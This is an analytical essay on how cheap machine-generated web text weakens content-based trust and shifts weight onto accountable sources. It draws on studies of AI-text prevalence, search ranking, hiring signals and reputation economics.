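# Trust in sources and accountable authorship as a defence against machine-generated content in search results

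## What changes for people who search when factual text costs almost nothing to write?

Source-based trust means believing a claim because of who stands behind it, and content-based trust means believing it because of what the text says and how it reads. People usually use both, but they rely on the source for facts they cannot test themselves, such as the side effects of a medicine or the deadline for a tax return. Good writing used to be evidence that someone had at least taken care over a page. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone can have a language model (a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to produce more) write a competent factual article in seconds. How an article reads is now poor evidence of the care behind it, so people depend more on the source, and on the search engines and AI systems that choose which sources they see.

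Suppose someone searches for whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with ramipril, a common tablet for high blood pressure. The results include a hospital's patient page, a newspaper's health column and an article on a website with no named owner. A language model wrote that article along with several thousand others, and the site's owner never read it. All three pages are clear and calm, have neat subheadings and tell the reader to ask a pharmacist. If they disagree about how much the combination matters for someone with weak kidneys, the reader cannot tell from the wording which is right, but can still consider who published each page. Patients can complain to the hospital, and a newspaper that gets medical advice wrong can damage its reputation. Readers of the anonymous article do not know whom to hold responsible, and if the site gets a bad reputation, its owner can open another one under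 a new address.

### Writing and checking

A source is the publisher, site or author that a reader or search engine treats as the origin of a page. Accountable authorship means publication by an identifiable person or organisation, such as a hospital or newspaper, that others can blame for errors and that loses something when they do.

Machine-generated text is text that a language model wrote wholly or mainly, whether or not a person reviewed it. Unreviewed text is text published without anyone checking its claims, whoever or whatever wrote it. The two overlap and people often confuse them, but a hospital can have a pharmacist correct a patient page that a model drafted, and a blogger can type a dosage from memory without looking it up. Only the missing check is a fault in itself, because a patient who reads a correct page loses nothing if a machine drafted it.

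There is some evidence that machine-written text can spread without factual errors becoming more common. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled newly archived web pages each month from August 2022 to May 2025. A language model extracted up to five checkable claims from each page, and fifty paid annotators searched for evidence on them. The share of claims that the annotators refuted did not rise with the share of AI text (the correlation was −0.19, statistically indistinguishable from zero). In a survey by the same team, however, three quarters of American adults leaned towards the view that they were encountering false information more often as AI content spread.

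The finding is weaker than it may look because the study has only one data point per month, so it could easily have missed a modest difference in accuracy between generated and human-written pages. The sample covers web pages of every kind, so it doesn't show how accurate generated pages are on medicine in particular. The team also could not tell which pages someone had reviewed. Still, if machine authorship by itself made pages unreliable, the study should have found some drop in accuracy as generated pages rose from almost none to about a third of new pages.

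The better reason for concern is that cheap writing changes the incentive to check. To test their methods in *DeGenTWeb*, a study led from the University of Southern California, He and Govindan (2026) had language models fill about 1,500 websites of some fifteen pages each. Their budget was $300, or one or two cents a page. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026), a study by Graphite, a marketing agency that helps companies win visitors from search, puts the price of paying people to write content at "hundreds of dollars".

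The cent or two covers only the writing, and a pharmacist still has to be paid to check the article for mistakes. If an article once cost $200 to write and $50 to check (the figures are invented, but the proportions are plausible), a publisher who skipped the check saved a fifth of the total. When writing costs two cents, skipping the check saves almost all of it. Language models have therefore made unreviewed text proportionally much cheaper than reviewed text.

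The anonymous site in the example resembles real ones. He and Govindan found a group of 18 sites on recipes, home and lifestyle that all sent their advertising income to a single account. Each site credited every article to one invented author with a generated portrait and a bland biography. The sites had between 8,358 and 26,316 posts each and more than 290,000 in total, too many for a small editorial staff to have checked.

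### How a page reaches the reader

A search engine works in three stages, which Google describes in its guide for website owners, and pages drop out at each one. In the first, crawling, programs follow links from known pages to new ones and download what they find, but they don't visit every page. In the second, indexing, software analyses the text of each page, groups near-identical pages, picks one to represent each group, and stores the results in a very large database called the index. Google doesn't guarantee any page a place in the index, and it lists low-quality content as a common obstacle. In the third, when somebody types a query, the engine finds matching pages in the index and orders them using what Google describes as hundreds of factors. A ranking signal is any measured property of a page or site that affects this order.

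An AI answer adds another layer to search, in which a language model writes a reply from retrieved pages, usually with links to some of them. Google offers such replies as AI Overviews and AI Mode. According to Google's guide to these features, the model first issues several related queries. If the question is how to fix a lawn full of weeds, it may also search for the best herbicides and for ways to prevent weeds. Google's ordinary ranking systems then fetch pages from its ordinary index for the model to use. A page outside the index cannot appear among the links, so the factors that determine ranking also largely determine what goes into the answer.

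The person asking about ibuprofen may now see the three pages combined into one paragraph. AI answers appear at the top of the results for most Google queries in the United States, according to *Google Search*, an assessment by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families. On its help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, Google warns users that the feature "can and will make mistakes" and advises them to check important information in more than one place.

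Neither layer shows whether anyone has checked a page's claims. Google's policy on mass-produced pages prohibits making separate pages for every variation of a query primarily to manipulate rankings or AI responses, but it allows using a language model to help write a page that meets the usual standards. Google leaves much of the work of ensuring accuracy to publishers. *Google Search Consolidated Its AI Documentation* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 the company added advice to its guide telling site owners to look for factual errors on their pages and update information when it changes, so that AI responses represent their content accurately. A hospital will probably do this anyway, but the owner of a site with 26,000 unread recipes will not.

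### How much generated text there is

The agency Graphite has the best-known figures on new articles. It drew about 55,400 English pages at random from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that captures a snapshot of the public web about once a month. It kept articles, including list-style ones, that had at least 100 words and a publication date between January 2020 and March 2026. It ran each one through three AI detectors, programs that estimate from the text alone whether a language model wrote it, and averaged the results. Graphite counted an article as AI-generated if the detectors attributed most of it to a model.

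The machine-generated share of new articles reached 35.9% in the year after ChatGPT's launch and 48% after two years. Since early 2025 it has stayed around half, with 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026. Graphite suspects that the growth stopped because publishers noticed that generated articles did badly in search, but it has not tested this. Axios points out in *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), its news report on the figures, that many writers now use AI for an outline, a draft or a final polish, so dividing articles into human and machine is cruder than the chart makes it look.

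Dolezal and colleagues estimated that about 35% of new English-language web pages in the first half of 2025 were AI-generated or AI-assisted. Their estimate is the source of the claim that about 35% of new websites are AI-generated, but it covers individual pages rather than whole sites, and it includes text that a person wrote with some help from a model. A doctor's article could be counted if she asked a chatbot to tidy up her grammar. The team sampled web addresses from the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's store of old pages, and judged the earliest saved copy of each page by its longest paragraph.

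Both studies measure new content, but people also search two or three decades of older pages, which lower the AI-written share. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found signs of AI authorship on 10% of the English pages in a July 2026 snapshot, but on more than a third of those dating from after ChatGPT's release. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated the share at about 24% of pages across all languages in August 2026, and at 32.8% of English pages, more than three times Pew's figure.

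Both teams used Common Crawl and shared a detector, so the gap must come mostly from method. Pew reported the raw share of pages that the detector flagged. Visokay and colleagues added a second detector, corrected statistically for false alarms and missed cases, and left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. Their correction is a reason to prefer the higher figure, though it depends on assumptions about how the detectors perform on unlabelled text. It seems safest to treat the overall level as uncertain by a factor of two or three. Pew also notes in its methodology that Common Crawl probably under-represents pages behind paywalls and logins, which include much professionally edited journalism. This limitation affects every study that uses the archive.

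The teams agree much more closely on where generated text appears. Visokay and colleagues found it on 29.5% of .com pages and on about 6% of .gov and .edu pages, the addresses of American government bodies and universities. Pew's figures are lower, at around 10% and 1%, but show the same pattern. Visokay and colleagues also sorted sites by how many other well-linked sites link to them. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages on the best-linked sites and 27.5% on the least-linked, which were mostly those of small businesses, local organisations and individuals. The two least-linked groups accounted for almost four fifths of the growth since the end of 2021.

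Graphite found that the generated share of new articles has levelled off at half, while Visokay and colleagues found that the generated share of the web overall is rising faster, by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025 against 4.6 in the two years before. Both can be true, because new articles that are half generated still raise the average of a web whose older pages were almost all written by people. Graphite also counts only articles, and some of the recent growth is probably in other kinds of pages. Many of the generated sites that He and Govindan found belonged to service businesses such as plumbers, heating contractors and clinics.

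None of these studies measures how much text went unreviewed. Detectors identify wording typical of language models. They misjudge some pages, and they cannot show whether a pharmacist reviewed the draft. The unchecked share of the web could be well below the machine-written share if many publishers review their drafts, or well above it, since people have always published things they did not check.

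### How much of it people see

The share of generated text in search results matters more to readers than its share of the web, because a wrong page that no one finds does little harm. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* (2025) covered 31,493 search phrases in ten subject areas. About 14% of the articles that ranked in Google were mainly AI-generated, and at the very top of the results the share was 7%. When a search phrase returned both kinds of article, the human-written ones tended to rank higher. Among articles cited by ChatGPT and the answer engine Perplexity, 18% were mainly AI-generated.

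A year later the software company Ahrefs published a study of a larger sample. Law (2026), in *Google Doesn’t Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content (331k Pages Studied)*, estimated the percentage of each page's text that a model wrote. The estimates averaged 27.1% for pages in first position and 30.9% for pages in tenth.

Graphite's 14% and Ahrefs' nearly 30% measure different things, so they don't show that AI content doubled within a year. Graphite counted pages that were mostly AI, while Ahrefs averaged the share of AI text per page. If a model wrote three sentences out of ten in every result, Ahrefs' average would be 30% and Graphite's share would be zero. Law's breakdown allows a rough conversion because it gives the share of pages that scored 50% or more, which was 16.5% in first position and 21.2% in tenth. Those figures are much closer to Graphite's 14%, but the studies differ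 in nearly every other respect.

| | Graphite | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 31,493 phrases, June 2025 | 100,000 searches, June 2026 |
| Results covered | First two pages of results | Top ten |
| Pages kept | English articles and list-style articles | About 150,000 pages of at least 350 words that Ahrefs had already crawled |
| Detector | Surfer | Ahrefs' own |
| What the headline figure means | Share of pages that are mostly AI | Average share of AI text per page |

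The higher numbers for 2026 may therefore reflect a year of growth, a different detector, or the inclusion of pages that are not articles. The published data are not enough to separate these explanations.

Ahrefs also checked whether Google indexes generated pages. In a separate sample of roughly 100,000 pages, one per site, it found 49.28% of those with little AI text in the index, compared with 40.35% of those with a score of 80% or more. Google does not open its index to outsiders, so Ahrefs inferred that a page was indexed from signs such as a ranking for at least one search phrase. Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Results Still Rank Heavily AI-Flagged Pages* (2026), a trade-press reading of the data, rightly treats both percentages as minimum estimates and the gap between them as the result. Law's explanation is that heavy use of AI tends to go with poor content, and that Google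 acts on the poor content. He also concedes that sites full of generated text may be newer and less established.

Graphite and Ahrefs both sell search marketing services. Graphite, an agency, gains if companies come to believe that cheap generated articles do not work. Ahrefs sells the detector that produced its scores, and many of its customers are marketers who would be glad to learn that Google tolerates AI writing. These interests do not make the numbers wrong, and both firms describe their methods in some detail, but a check from outside the industry is still useful.

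He and Govindan provide one for a different search engine, Microsoft's Bing. During 2025 they submitted the titles of 10,000 how-to articles as queries and examined fifteen pages from each of some 18,000 sites in the results. Language models had written most of the text on 13.6% of those sites. Bing ranked these sites only slightly lower than the rest, with a median rank of 12 against 11. In 43.8% of the searches, at least one of the top ten results led to such a site, which suggests that people who look up how to do something will often come across one. Both percentages are minimums, because the detector misses text from the newest models.

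About half of new articles are machine-generated, compared with roughly a seventh of the articles that rank in search results. Google may well filter out some generated text, but part of the gap exists because search results include pages from every year, while Graphite's 50% figure covers only the latest. Another part probably exists because generated pages are concentrated on sites that few others link to, and are rarest on government, university and other well-connected sites. A search engine that ranked established sources higher would therefore show a smaller share of generated text than the web contains, even if it didn't try to detect any.

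## Why do readers judge the source when they cannot check the claim?

People learn most of what they know about medicine, law or distant countries from what others tell them. Philosophers call this testimony, and they disagree about what makes it reasonable to rely on it. One tradition, going back to Thomas Reid in the eighteenth century, holds that people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason not to. Its opponents hold that hearers need their own grounds for thinking a speaker reliable. The person asking about ibuprofen and ramipril does not have to settle that dispute. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a paper on how laypeople can choose between rival authorities, points out that a general permission to believe does not help when two sources contradict each other. The reader cannot believe both the hospital and the anonymous article, so they need some evidence for preferring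 one.

### Checking the claim and checking the speaker

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people have mental abilities that protect them from misinformation. Vigilance towards the content means comparing a new statement with what the hearer already believes. Suppose you think Gil is a doctor and a friend tells you he is 22. Medical training takes too long for both to be true, so you have to give up either your belief about Gil or some of your confidence in the friend. Vigilance towards the source means judging the speaker's competence and benevolence, that is, whether she has the information and whether she means to share it honestly.

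Sperber and colleagues compare trusting what others say to walking down a busy street. Pedestrians can trust one another not to collide because everyone pays some attention to the people around them, and more when somebody is behaving oddly.

Readers can check a claim only against what they already know. Anyone would reject a page that gave 31 February as the deadline for a tax return, whoever published it. But a patient who reads that ibuprofen is "rarely a concern" for people with weak kidneys probably knows too little about kidneys to notice the error. A language model learns from what people have already written, so its mistakes are more likely to be plausible ones that readers miss, such as a wrong dose, than obvious ones, such as an impossible date.

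Readers who cannot check a claim can still judge its source. This also saves effort, since a reader who decides to trust a hospital can rely on that decision for many later questions. But trust ought to vary with the topic and the circumstances. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, whom you can believe about Japanese prints except when she is selling one. Keeping track of such exceptions is hard work, so people often fall back on a general impression. They may trust a newspaper's health column more than it deserves because the paper has excellent political reporters.

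### What a layperson has to go on

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might have for judging between two experts who disagree: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. The list, written two decades before ChatGPT, is useful for separating the evidence a language model can produce by writing from the evidence it cannot.

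Arguments are the easiest evidence of expertise to produce. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only experts can know whether it is true, and exoteric if outsiders can tell as well. Most premises in an expert's argument are esoteric, so a novice can rarely follow it to its conclusion and must judge the expert's performance instead. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, that is some sign that the first knows the subject better. Goldman was already wary of treating speed and smoothness as signs too, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have both. A language model can supply the technical premises, the objections and the smooth replies at once.

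Agreement looks harder to fake, but its value depends on something that readers cannot see on the page. Goldman shows this with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of some evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Let H be the claim, and let X and Y stand for two experts' assertions of it. When both assert it, the ratio is

(P(X | H) ÷ P(X | not H)) × (P(Y | X, H) ÷ P(Y | X, not H)).

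If X is four times as likely to assert the claim when it is true as when it is false, the first bracket is 4. If Y repeats whatever X asserts, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, so the bracket equals 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if Y agrees with X 40% of the time regardless of the truth, because the bracket is then 0.4 ÷ 0.4 = 1. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong, for instance because Y ran a separate experiment.

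Twenty websites with different owners may all reassure a patient about ibuprofen because the owners asked the same model the same question. The patient sees twenty sources and cannot tell from the wording whether all of the owners checked the claim or none did.

Appraisals and credentials are easy to fake on a web page, but some can be checked elsewhere. A site can print "medically reviewed by" and a name for free, and the name may be invented, as the authors were on the 18 linked sites that He and Govindan found. A real reviewer's medical degree is in a university's records and their licence is on a regulator's register, and a model cannot add an entry to either by writing a page.

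Readers can also judge a source by its interests. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Knowing who paid is therefore useful. But a page's account of its own finances can be made up like the rest of its text, and readers cannot look into the interests of an unnamed owner.

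Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence, and that novices can sometimes check it without expertise. Hardly anyone today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in the next century, but on that day anyone standing in the street there will know. In Goldman's terms, the statement changes from esoteric to exoteric, meaning that outsiders can now check it. People who see astronomers get such predictions right again and again can infer that astronomers have knowledge that they themselves lack. The same goes for a mechanic whose repairs work. Once outsiders have verified a few experts, they can also give some credit to the people those experts train or recommend.

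A track record builds up only under a persistent identity, a name that its holder keeps over time and could not easily replace. The name can be a pseudonym.

| Goldman's evidence | What a model can write | What lies outside the text |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Premises, references, objections and replies | Whether the premises are true |
| Agreement | Any number of pages that concur | Whether anyone reached the conclusion independently |
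| Appraisals and credentials | A title, a biography, a "reviewed by" line | The register entry, and the reviewer's actual work |
| Interests | A disclosure statement | Who owns the site and who pays for it |
| Track record | A boast about past accuracy | What the source published earlier, and how it turned out |

### How good writing stopped being evidence

Readers have also long judged a text by how much effort seems to have gone into it. *About Authenticity in Information Retrieval* (Potthast, 2025), a keynote to researchers who study search, remarks that the digital information society "relied on the fact that writing is difficult". Now a text can look as if it took effort when it took none. Potthast expects the effort to move to readers, who will have to work out whether a text is authentic. Some already treat frequent dashes as a sign of machine writing. The prediction comes from a talk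 and is not backed by measurements of readers, and dashes could at most show whether a person or a machine drafted a page, not whether anyone checked it.

Good writing can be a clue that someone has checked a page. Suppose, as an invented example, that someone has checked half of 1,000 pages on a medical topic. If 90% of the checked pages and 30% of the unchecked pages read well, then 450 checked pages and 150 unchecked pages read well. A page that reads well therefore has a 75% chance of having been checked (450 out of 600), compared with 50% for a page picked at random.

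If language models do much of the writing, unchecked pages become more common. When only 200 in 1,000 pages are checked and 90% of both kinds read well, 180 checked pages and 720 unchecked ones read well. A well-written page then has a 20% chance (180 in 900) of having been checked. That is the same as the share of checked pages overall, so readers can't use the quality of the prose to judge whether a page was checked.

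Unchecked pages have multiplied and their prose has improved. Together, these changes make a well-written page less likely to have been checked than either change would alone. If unchecked pages had multiplied but 70% of them still read badly, a well-written page would have about a 43% chance of having been checked. If their prose had improved but half of all pages were still checked, the chance would be 50%.

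Suppose some pages also carry a publisher's mark, such as the name of a known hospital, and that it appears on 50% of checked pages and 5% of unchecked ones. Among the well-written pages, 90 checked and 36 unchecked ones have it. A marked page is therefore checked with a probability of 90 in 126, or about 71%, nearly as high as good writing alone used to give. Marks on 20% and 2% of pages would give the same probability, because the ratio is still ten to one, but they would help readers less often. If careless sites could show the mark as easily as careful ones, the ratio would collapse, as it did for good writing, and the probability would drop back to 20%. The mark's value to readers therefore depends on what a publisher would lose by lending its name to unchecked pages.

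### Evidence from job applications

No one has measured how well good writing used to indicate that a web page had been checked. Economists have measured something similar in hiring, where they can see the text, the effort and the result. In his theory of signalling, Michael Spence argued in 1973 that a signal is informative when it is easier for able people to send than for others. A carefully tailored application could be such a signal, because people who understand a job need less effort to write about it convincingly.

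Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested the idea on Freelancer.com, a marketplace where people bid for short remote jobs. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024 and 2.7 million applications, each with a price and a short written proposal. A language model graded the proposals on nine criteria, such as whether the applicant had read the job description and avoided stock phrases. Galdin and Silbert gave tailoring to the job twice the weight of general quality, but gave no credit for tailoring if the applicant had pasted nearly the same text elsewhere. They measured effort as the time from an applicant's first click on the job to submission.

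Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher on tailoring improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting the price by $25.67, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to prefer tailored proposals. The same applicant wrote a more tailored proposal when she spent longer on it, and among those who got the job, the ones who had spent longer were more likely to finish it with a five-star rating. Applicants spent only about a minute and a half on average, but that was enough effort to tell them apart.

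In applications from late March 2024 onwards, the same improvement in a proposal was worth $14.85, and proposals no longer predicted whether the job would go well. In April 2023 the platform had introduced a tool that drafts proposals at a click. Proposals written with it scored 11.88 on average on a scale that runs to 18, against 5.16 for proposals before ChatGPT. Among the tool's users, those who spent more time tended to submit lower-scoring proposals, yet time spent still predicted a good result. Employers could no longer identify these more careful applicants from the text. The equivalent on the web would be a hospital whose checking still makes its pages more accurate, although they read like everyone else's.

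Galdin and Silbert estimated how losing the signal from written proposals affects hiring by modelling the market before ChatGPT and then removing the proposals altogether. In the model, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures are for a complete loss of the signal, which had not happened by 2024, since employers were still paying something for a better proposal.

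A comparison of two periods can also pick up other changes, and applications per job had roughly doubled, from 29 to 63. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked more closely at the months around the tool's launch, using a different measure of tailoring and over five million applications on the same platform. The link between tailoring and employer replies weakened by 52%, starting in the first month. The drop was larger among employers who had hired recently, perhaps because they noticed sooner that the letters had changed. GPT-4 had come out only five weeks before the tool, so the timing cannot fully separate their effects, but both are the same kind of cause.

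Employers began to rely more on applicants' records. Cui and colleagues found that the link between replies and the platform's reputation score, which summarises a worker's past jobs, grew by 22%. In Galdin and Silbert's data, a one standard deviation increase in reputation was worth $27.96 before ChatGPT and $46.24 afterwards. The Bayesian example predicts this shift from content to source.

Reputation was a poor replacement, however. In Galdin and Silbert's estimated model, everything employers could observe about a worker apart from the proposal, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Employers may have relied on reputation more because it was what they had left. The same could easily happen with web pages. When prose stops being informative, a publisher's name can become relatively more useful and still give readers less information than good prose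 once did.

Other research on hiring is more mixed. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments in which language models improved weak applicants' cover letters most, making letters less informative. The improvements did not win applicants more interviews, because they came in standard passages that recruiters give little weight. According to *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, an Empiricrafting podcast episode with the economist Bo Cowgill, AI flattens the differences between applicants under some conditions and reveals skill more sharply under others. Careful publishers might similarly stand out if they used models to add detail that careless ones could not match, but a reader who cannot check a claim cannot check the detail either.

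Readers will probably adjust more slowly than employers did, and with worse information. Employers find out within days whether the work was any good, while the patient may never learn that a page was wrong. Employers can also check reputation scores, which Freelancer.com keeps itself, so workers cannot write their own. Readers have no such score for an unfamiliar website.

### Leaving the checking to someone else

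Even a reader with plenty of time could not investigate the source of every claim. *Institutions of epistemic vigilance*, by Szegőfi and Heintz, describes how some organisations check claims on behalf of their audience, with the newspaper press as the main example. In an imagined case, the police suspect a businessman, Mr V., of murdering his partner. A witness talks to the police, and a police spokesperson talks to a reporter, who looks for more witnesses and for pictures or camera footage. An editor checks the draft for inconsistencies and considers whether the evidence supports it, and the editor-in-chief decides whether it meets the paper's standards. Readers may then decline to do business with Mr V. without having met any of these people.

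Judging the source is much less work for the reader. She can judge one newspaper over years instead of judging the witness, the police and the reporter behind each story. Reporters can also specialise, so the paper as a whole can check things that no single reader or journalist could. A hospital that has a pharmacist read its patient pages offers the same service on a smaller scale.

Szegőfi and Heintz place the rise of reliable newspapers in the nineteenth century, another period when text suddenly became cheap. British governments abolished the taxes that had kept papers out of working-class hands, more people learned to read, and steam-powered presses raised output from about 300 impressions an hour to 20,000 pages. In England circulation went from 39 million copies in 1836 to 122 million in 1854. Readers had far more news than they could assess, and late in the century some papers, notably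 in the United States, invested in being reliable and found that readers would pay for it. Checking does not guarantee a newspaper's success, though, and many have done well without it. A flood of cheap text can therefore create demand for publishers who check, but such publishers may not appear, or may not be able to earn a living when a search engine summarises their work.

### Can readers judge sources any better than claims?

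Levy (2024) objects in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that a novice would need expertise to apply any of Goldman's criteria where it matters. A well-trained lobbyist can out-argue an honest scientist. Agreement among experts counts only if they are suitably independent, but scientists depend on one another all the time, and only a specialist can tell how much dependence is healthy in a given field. To use appraisals of experts, a novice must know which appraisers to trust. Each side accuses the other of having a vested interest, and the two sides usually disagree about track records as well.

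According to Levy, people use credentials and endorsements to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts well-known universities will trust the professors they employ. Someone who trusts a television channel that casts doubt on climate change will trust the experts it invites, and for equally sensible reasons, since the channel also introduces them with titles and positions. Both people may apply the criteria conscientiously, but they started out trusting different institutions.

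This seems right about long-running disputes with professors on both sides, such as Levy's main examples, climate change and Covid vaccines. The ibuprofen question is easier because the patient is choosing between a hospital, which employs people who know about drugs, and an unidentified source, rather than between two pharmacologists. Most factual searches are probably more like this than like a dispute between experts, and readers can settle them by judging the source, without any knowledge of the field.

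Levy's argument still implies that the method is limited, because it relies on the trust people already have and does little to correct misplaced trust. A patient who trusts hospitals will go to a hospital's page, but one who trusts a seller of herbal remedies will follow that seller's recommendations just as confidently. Levy concludes that philosophers should stop coaching novices and that societies should instead change the environment so that reliable news sources reach more people and real experts are easier to notice than charlatans. He compares this to the arrival of trade associations and regulation once buyers could no longer know their sellers personally. He also warns that any government or company running such a system will be tempted to abuse it. Both the proposal and the warning apply to search engines, which already determine which sources people notice.

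In *An Idle and Most False Imposition*, Shieber accepts that people are vigilant but denies that their vigilance tracks the truth. In lie-detection experiments, average accuracy has rarely exceeded 60%, compared with 50% for guessing, and results outside the laboratory are no better. People also misreport which cues they use. They often mention lack of eye contact, which has little to do with their verdicts. Shieber proposes that people exercise "Machiavellian vigilance", an alertness to qualities of a speaker that have no reliable connection with honesty or competence.

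Sperber and colleagues concede that lies are hard to detect from behaviour. They also report an experiment in which people who saw faces for a tenth of a second rated their trustworthiness much the same as people who had as long as they liked. They take this as a sign of how early people look for trustworthiness. Shieber replies, more convincingly, that the speed of a judgement does not make it accurate. The experiment suggests why an invented author might come with a generated portrait.

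Shieber's evidence counts against trusting a page because its author seems sincere, but much less against trusting it because of a record that others can inspect. The experiments mostly ask people to detect lies from a speaker's manner alone, and a language model can imitate a sincere manner. A medical register or an archive of past corrections holds the same information however well the reader judges character. It remains doubtful whether readers look at such records, and only experiments on their behaviour can settle that. Someone who picks a hospital's page because the logo looks official has made a good choice for a poor reason, and could be fooled by a site that had copied the logo.

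## What does a publisher or author stake, and when is it enough?

A hospital's name on a page is good evidence only if the hospital would lose something by putting its name on unchecked pages. Around 1980, economists worked out how much a firm must have to lose before it will keep promises that no court enforces. They wrote about consumer products, but the same reasoning applies to publishers.

### What a good name is worth

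In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) imagined a market where customers cannot judge a product before buying it but are otherwise unusually well informed. They know which firm made the product, and they tell one another immediately if it is bad. Nobody buys again from a firm that cheats. Managers care only about money and place no value on honesty itself.

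Even in this market, firms cheat if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of production. A firm that only covers its costs loses no profit when its customers leave, so it has an incentive to sell poor goods once at the price of good ones. Customers can keep it honest only by paying more than the product costs to make, which gives the firm future profits to lose. Klein and Leffler compare this premium to "protection money".

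In their model customers always find out. A publisher's mistakes may stay hidden, so the condition needs a probability. Let p be the chance of exposure, V the present value of everything the publisher will earn in future because of its good name, and G the one-off gain from cutting corners. Care pays if

p × V > G.

V is the sum of the name's future earnings, with later earnings discounted more. If the name brings in R a year and the discount rate is r, then V = R/(1 + r) + R/(1 + r)² + … = R/r.

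A hypothetical health publisher's reputation earns it an extra 200,000 euros a year after it has paid for its checks. At a discount rate of 10%, that reputation is worth 2 million euros. Its next 6,000 articles would cost 50 euros each to check, so skipping the checks would save 300,000 euros once. That saving is 15% of the reputation's value, so the publisher does better to check if the chance of exposure is above 15%.

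Most web pages are free to read, so the premium has to come in another form, such as more visits, better advertising rates, subscriptions or donations. If careful publishers earn no more than careless ones, V is zero and the condition fails no matter how likely exposure is.

*Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980) explains where the premium comes from. A new firm has no reputation, so customers pay it only what they would pay for the worst goods on the market. If they need a year to learn whether an article was checked, a careful newcomer that spends 50 euros checking each article loses that money in the first year. At 10% interest, Shapiro's formula sets the later premium at 10% of the checking cost, or 5 euros an article each year. That is just enough to repay the initial loss and to stop the publisher from "milking" its reputation, meaning cutting quality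 while customers still pay for the old standard.

### How generated text changes the sum

Language models make checked and unchecked articles cheaper to write by the same amount, so skipping a check still saves 50 euros, and lower writing costs alone do not change Shapiro's premium. The incentive to skip checks changes because a publisher can now produce far more articles.

An article that would earn 30 euros from advertising was not worth publishing when a person had to be paid to write it, but now it can be. A careful publisher still won't publish it, because checking it costs more than it earns, but a careless one keeps nearly all of the 30 euros. If the health publisher adds 24,000 such articles to its batch and checks nothing, it saves 300,000 euros on checks and earns 720,000 from advertising. The total gain of 1.02 million euros is 51% of what its name is worth, so checking is more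 profitable only if the chance of exposure is above 51%.

Publishing more unchecked articles also leaves more mistakes for people to find. If each article has a one in 30,000 chance of causing a scandal, 6,000 articles carry an 18% chance of at least one scandal and 30,000 carry a 63% chance. Checking would still be more profitable in both cases, though not by much. But the chance of exposure cannot rise above 100%, while the gain from not checking keeps growing with the number of articles. At 100,000 articles the gain is 3.12 million euros, so even certain exposure would not deter a publisher whose reputation is worth 2 million euros.

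Klein and Leffler found this limit in their mathematics. A price high enough to keep firms honest exists unless a cheating firm can expand its output enormously. At a real interest rate of 5%, the increase would have to exceed twenty times what the firm would sell honestly. They thought this unlikely because most producers' costs climb steeply when they expand that far, but the cost of generated text hardly climbs. A writer who checks one article every working day publishes about 250 a year, and the largest of the linked recipe sites that He and Govindan found had about a hundred times as many posts.

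The comparison somewhat exaggerates the danger, because a publisher cannot sell unlimited text. Klein and Leffler point out that a firm gains less from cheating if it can sell more only by cutting its price. Readers ask a limited number of questions, and the ten-thousandth recipe probably earns less than the first.

Language models also make it cheaper to start again. Klein and Leffler assume that a cheat cannot return to the industry under a new name, but the owner of a website can. What the owner really stakes is therefore the difference between carrying on and starting afresh. If V₀ is the value of future earnings under a new name and K is the cost of setting it up, the condition becomes

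p × (V − V₀ + K) > G.

An anonymous site might be worth 20,000 euros to its owner, while a replacement would be worth 19,700 and cost 200 to set up. The owner then stakes only 500 euros, which is the cost of checking ten articles. If the site has 10,000 articles, checking none of them saves 500,000 euros, so the owner would skip the checks even if exposure were certain. The set-up cost is realistic, since 10,000 pages cost between 100 and 200 dollars at the price He and Govindan paid.

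*Verified pseudonymity as governance technology* (Makridis, 2026) gives a similar condition for people who abuse others in online forums. The abuser weighs the pleasure of the insult against the chance of detection multiplied by the standing he would lose plus the cost of a new account.

### Why newcomers pay for other people's throwaway names

If dishonest owners can easily replace their names, readers have reason to distrust every new name, including honest ones. Friedman and Resnick showed in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) that this distrust is very hard to avoid.

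In their model, a large group of players meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both cheat, each gets 0. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the other player loses 1. Everyone can look up what each name has done before. In every round, some players leave for good and newcomers replace them.

When names are permanent, almost everybody stays honest if players cooperate with everyone except those who misbehaved in the previous round. When players can change names for free, one can cheat, collect a payoff of 2, and come back under a new name that everyone treats well. In theory the group could prevent this by agreeing to stop cooperating permanently after one act of cheating, but then one malicious player, or one who hit the wrong key, would end cooperation for everybody.

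A sturdier arrangement is for newcomers to have to "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players, who are allowed to cheat them at least some of the time. Players who have been through this do not want to repeat it, so they keep their names and behave well.

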